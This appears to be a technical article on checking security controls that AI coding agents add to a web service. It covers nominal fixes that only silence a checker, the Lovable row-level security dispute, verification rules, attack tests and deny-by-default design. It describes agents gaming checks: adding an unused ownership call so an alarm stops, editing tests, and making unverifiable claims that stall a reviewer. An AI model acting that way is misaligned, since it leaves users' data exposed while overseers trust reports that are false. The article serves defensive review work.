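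Some of these alarms will be false, for example if nginx already limits logins. A person can then record an exception with the control's location, and a test through the public address can confirm that the control is there. The agent shouldn't be able to approve its own exceptions.

### Controls that only satisfy the checker

The agent now learns that the delete route has no ownership check, and adds one:

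```python
@app.delete("/invoices/<int:id>")
def delete_invoice(id):
    user = current_user()
    if not user.may("delete_invoices"):
        abort(403)
    owns(user, id)
    db.execute("DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", [id])
    return "", 204
```

`owns` returns false for a stranger, but nothing uses the result, so the deletion goes ahead. The alarm stops because a search for paths that avoid `owns` finds none. The flaw is as serious as before, but a simple rule can no longer find it. The agent can cause this without intending to deceive anyone, if it considers the task finished once the alarm stops.

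Nobody seems to have measured how often agents add such nominal controls, but research on automated repair gives some idea of the risk. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that fixes warnings from a static analyser. Each patch has to compile, pass the tests and pass a fresh run of the analyser. The system accepted 9 patches that the full set of checks would have rejected when it skipped the tests, and 123 when it skipped the fresh analysis. Running the analyser again is therefore well worth doing, but the comparison can't reveal nominal fixes, because a patch that passes all the checks counts as a success.

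The agent that wrote the code may also decide that a warning is false and suppress it. In one example, it took care to look up every use of the function first. A person should still approve the suppression if the warning is about a missing security control.

The system in *Verify Before You Fix* (2026) repairs only flaws that it has confirmed by running an exploit. It counts a repair as successful when the detector no longer flags the patched code, and it passes the case to a person after five failed attempts. A clean result from the detector is weak evidence that the flaw is gone if the patch could have changed only what the detector recognises. Running the original exploit again would be a better test.

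Repairing vulnerabilities is difficult for agents even when they don't have to satisfy a checker. In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to find and fix vulnerabilities planted in 353 small projects, which had a median of six attack paths each. The best combination of model and agent software completely repaired only 28 percent of the projects. The repairs raised the average score from 44.5 out of 100 to between 51 and 76, depending on the agent, so many repairs were partial. An agent that knows which control is missing would probably do better, because these agents had to find the flaws themselves.

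In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), later security audits found defects that earlier ones had missed, but some repairs could break working code. After each repair, the procedure should therefore restart from the first check, even for routes that had already passed.

### Row-level security in Lovable applications

A public dispute in 2025 shows that checking whether a security control is present can prove little. Many applications built with Lovable store their data with Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. The user's browser connects directly to the database with a key that is public by design. Row-level security, a PostgreSQL feature, protects the data by restricting which rows each user can read or change.

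Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, describes changing a request from one Lovable-built site and receiving its whole table of users. He and a colleague then wrote a script that visited the homepages of 1,645 Lovable projects, captured their requests and altered them to ask for all the data. It found 303 inadequately protected endpoints in 170 projects, about 10 percent of those scanned. The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and API keys. The script examined only homepages, so it probably missed other unprotected endpoints. It also had no policy specifying which data each project meant to make public, so some of the tables may have been public on purpose. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable.

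In April 2025 Lovable introduced a security scan. According to Palmer, it checked only whether any row-level security policy existed, not whether the policy was correct. A month later he tested the first site again. The site now had a control that restricted requests from logged-in users, but when he removed the authorization header, the database treated him as an anonymous visitor and let him read and write freely. He added a record with its payment status set to "paid" without paying. Palmer doesn't say whether anyone added the control to satisfy the scan.

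The official record is disputed, and NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives Lovable's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. The entry describes the policy as "insufficient", and GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, lists the case under CWE-863, incorrect authorization. But Palmer attributes the first site's original flaw to an absent configuration, and his disclosure to the companies describes policies as "missing / insufficient". The scan's altered requests succeeded whether the policy was missing or insufficient.

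For the invoice service, correct row-level security would take two statements:

```sql
alter table invoices enable row level security;

create policy own_invoices on invoices
    using (owner_id = auth.uid());
```

The first turns the feature on, and the second lets users reach only their own rows. If the database otherwise allows visitors to read the table, there are five cases to consider:

| Row-level security | Policy | Does a policy exist? | Can strangers read the invoices? |
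|---|---|---|---|
| Off | None | No | Yes |
| Off | Owner only | Yes | Yes |
| On | None | No | No |
| On | Always true | Yes | Yes |
| On | Owner only | Yes | No |

A scanner that checks only whether a policy exists gets three of the five tables wrong. It passes two open tables and flags a closed one.

Better rules can correct these mistakes. Supabase's *Advisors* documents fixed checks, including one for policies on tables where row-level security is off and another for conditions that are always true, such as `true` or `1=1`. The second check can raise a false alarm on a table that is meant to be public. It also misses conditions like `auth.uid() is not null`, which isn't always true but would let every logged-in customer read every invoice.

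The same documentation contains two remedies that stop a warning without solving the problem. One applies to the warning about tables whose names and columns anonymous visitors can see. If a team moves that access from anonymous visitors to logged-in users, the warning stops, but anyone who creates an account can still see the names and columns. Supabase has a second check for this.

The other remedy is simply wrong. In its example, employees should see the data only of colleagues in their own department and below their own grade. Two overlapping policies expose too much, so the documentation merges them into one:

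```sql
department = current_user_department()
or grade_level >= current_user_grade_level()
```

This remedy clears the warning about multiple policies. But because the conditions are joined by `or`, it still exposes everybody in the department, and it also exposes everybody outside the department at or above the employee's own grade. An agent that copied it would pass the check but leave the data exposed.

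Some tools encourage more care before an edit. For example, React Doctor's rule *Supabase table created without Row Level Security* includes instructions to confirm the match and gather evidence from the repository before changing anything. These steps help prevent unnecessary edits, but they don't ensure that an edit is adequate.

### Putting the burden of proof on the defence

The third step is to treat each control that is present as unproven until something confirms it. FLINT, for example, accepts its language model's report that an operation needs protection, but counts a check only after verifying it. The two reports need different treatment because a wrongly reported defect wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, whereas a wrongly accepted check hides a flaw.

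Yang and colleagues tested the rule by comparing FLINT with a version that mostly accepted the model's output about checks. Both used the same model output for the 69 pairs of flawed and repaired endpoints.

| Treatment of claimed checks | Flawed versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly believed | 71% | 37% | 39% |
| Verified | 85% | 27% | 63% |

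Verification caught more flaws and raised fewer false alarms. It kept most of this advantage when the researchers removed the extra round in which the model answers objections.

None of the 2,926 fabricated claims mentioned earlier cleared an operation known to be unguarded. The four that did clear an operation were all on one endpoint, where the claims happened to be true.

But when the model included the false claims in its first description of an endpoint, the verdict often became less certain. On 52 of 96 flagged endpoints, a definite finding became a lead, which means FLINT could no longer decide. The claims had no such effect when the model offered them later as a defence. A merge procedure therefore can't treat "undecided" as approval, or an agent could get past it by making claims that nobody can check.

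The rule's drawback is that FLINT still flagged 27 percent of the repaired versions. Counting only FLINT's most confident findings lowered that to 4.5 percent, but flagged only 48 percent of the flawed versions. Running the model twice and keeping only the findings that appeared in both runs helped slightly, flagging 23 percent of the repaired versions and 81 percent of the flawed ones.

FLINT also isn't the best at recognising nominal controls. In the test with 31 planted faults, it accepted the real repair and rejected the broken imitation in 18 cases, compared with 24 for Claude Code, 23 for Codex CLI and 10 for the model without an agent. It is therefore worth having an agent flag suspect controls as well, even if its approval shouldn't be enough to clear a control.

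### Trying to get past each control

Running an attack is the most direct way to expose a nominal control. For the delete route, the test needs two customers:

```python
def test_only_the_owner_can_delete(alice, bob):
    invoice = create_invoice(owner=bob)
    assert alice.delete(f"/invoices/{invoice}").status_code == 404
    assert exists(invoice)
    assert bob.delete(f"/invoices/{invoice}").status_code == 204
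    assert not exists(invoice)
```

When Alice asks to delete Bob's invoice, the service deletes it. This exposes the unused result of the call to `owns`. The test also needs Bob's request, because a route that refused everybody would pass a test that used only Alice's.

If the coding agent can edit this test, it can make the test pass without fixing the route. Luo and colleagues kept their security tests hidden from the agents. They also checked the tests by deliberately breaking a secure version of each project and requiring the tests to detect the flaw. The invoice team can do the same by removing the ownership check and confirming that the test fails, because a test that passes either way can't show whether the check is present.

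Passing tests don't prove that a control is sufficient. Luo and colleagues report that a security expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. Analysis and testing work best together because analysis can cover cases that nobody thought to test, and a test can reveal that the deployed service doesn't match the assumptions used in the analysis.

Suppose the agent's second commit adds all seven missing controls. The analysis and the tests reject the unused ownership check and a login limit that attackers can avoid with a forged address. The agent corrects both in its third commit. The team keeps the successful attacks as permanent tests so that a later commit can't bring the flaws back unnoticed.

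### What each verdict may do

| Verdict | Evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Some path has no recognised control | Blocks the merge until the agent adds one or a person records an exception |
| Insufficient | A forbidden request succeeds | Blocks the merge |
| Verified | The analysis confirms the control, and the attacks fail | Meets the obligation until the code or the policy changes |
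| Undecided | A suspected flaw without a working attack, or a control that the analysis can't confirm | Goes to a person before the merge |
| Approved by a language model | The model's opinion | None |

A verdict of "verified" should list the assumptions behind it. If the login limit depends on nginx replacing a header, a change to the nginx configuration should trigger a new review of the limit, even if the application hasn't changed.

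The procedure is useful only if few cases reach the last step, because a person who has to approve a hundred doubtful checks a day will stop reading them. Luo and colleagues had a model rate each patch twice in separate calls, and an expert reviewed the patch if the ratings differed by more than 20 points out of 100. This selected 41 of 353 patches, and the expert judged 29 of the 41 incomplete. Checking for disagreement is easy, but it misses cases where both calls make the same mistake.

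The person should receive the evidence and a narrow question, such as "May an accountant who can read an invoice also delete it?", because a broad question like "Is this route secure?" tends to get a quick approval. Once the team has added the answer to the narrow question to the policy, the tools can apply it to later commits.

A person can also notice that the policy itself is wrong. The invoice service lets only customers in good standing pay, so a customer suspended for an unpaid bill cannot pay it. The tools would verify this restriction without flagging the problem.

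### Whether a different model should review the code

Code may be better reviewed by a different model from the one that wrote it, because a reviewer based on the same model may share the author's blind spots. As an invented example, suppose an agent leaves flaws in 10 routes, and a reviewer with unrelated weaknesses misses one flaw in five, so two get through on average. A reviewer based on the same model might share the misunderstanding behind five of the flaws and miss all five, plus one in five of the rest, so six would get through on average. There is little direct evidence about how much the errors of author and reviewer overlap.

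Some results suggest that the reviewer's instructions and access to code matter more than which model does the review. The model that found nothing wrong with the access-token deletion in isolation found the flaw when it ran as an agent with access to the whole repository. In the experiment by Deng, Fan and Meng, agents often recognised a risk in code but delivered it anyway. A fresh session of the same model, asked only to find flaws, might well have reported the risk.

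Changing the model can also make a reviewer worse. When Yang and colleagues tried a larger model in FLINT, the share of pairs told apart fell from 63 to 30 percent. A team that switches reviewers should therefore test the new one before relying on it.

Adding a different model to the review is sensible if the team can afford it, particularly for questions that the fixed rules leave open. It is more important that the reviewer starts from the obligations and the code, without taking the author's explanation on trust. If the author comments that another service checks ownership, the reviewer should verify it. Fixed rules and attack tests also don't share a language model's blind spots, although they have gaps of their own.

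### Denying access by default

Teams can also design the application so that a forgotten control shuts users out instead of letting them in. OWASP recommends denying any request that no rule explicitly allows, and applying permission checks across the whole application so that programmers don't have to add them to each function. Once row-level security is on, a table without a policy returns no rows through Supabase's interface, so the programmer sees an empty page and notices the problem at once.

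For logins, Django has included a middleware since version 5.1 that requires one on every route unless the programmer marks it as an exception. Authorization is harder to apply globally because each operation needs its own decision, but the framework can at least raise an error if no decision took place. Pundit, an authorization library for Ruby on Rails, has an optional check of this kind. In the invoice service, the two measures could look like this:

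```python
PUBLIC = {"login"}

@app.before_request
def require_login():
    if request.endpoint not in PUBLIC:
        current_user()

@app.after_request
def require_authorization(response):
    if (request.endpoint not in PUBLIC
            and response.status_code < 400
            and not g.get("authorization_ran")):
        raise RuntimeError("no authorization ran")
    return response
```

The team's authorization function sets `authorization_ran` whenever it runs. If an agent adds a route without calling the function, every request to that route that would otherwise succeed ends in an error, so even an ordinary test or demonstration of the feature fails. Previously, a demonstration would not have revealed the omission.

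The error comes too late to protect the data because the second function runs after the route has finished, when the service may already have deleted the invoice. The team can prevent this by putting the same test inside the function that writes to the database, which then won't run until an authorization decision has taken place.

Access can also bypass the default, as the WebSocket connections did in DryRun's racing games. According to Supabase's *Row Level Security*, database views normally ignore row-level security because they run with their creator's privileges. Some database functions do the same, and by default anybody may call a new one. OWASP also advises teams to specify their settings explicitly, since a library's defaults may change in a later version.

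With these defaults in place, a reviewer no longer has to search every route for a missing login or authorization call. The list of exceptions needs close attention instead, because adding one name to `PUBLIC` switches off both checks for that route. The reviewer still has to judge whether each authorization decision is correct. For example, the permission-only delete route raises no error because it calls an authorization function, but any customer in good standing can use it to delete somebody else's invoice.
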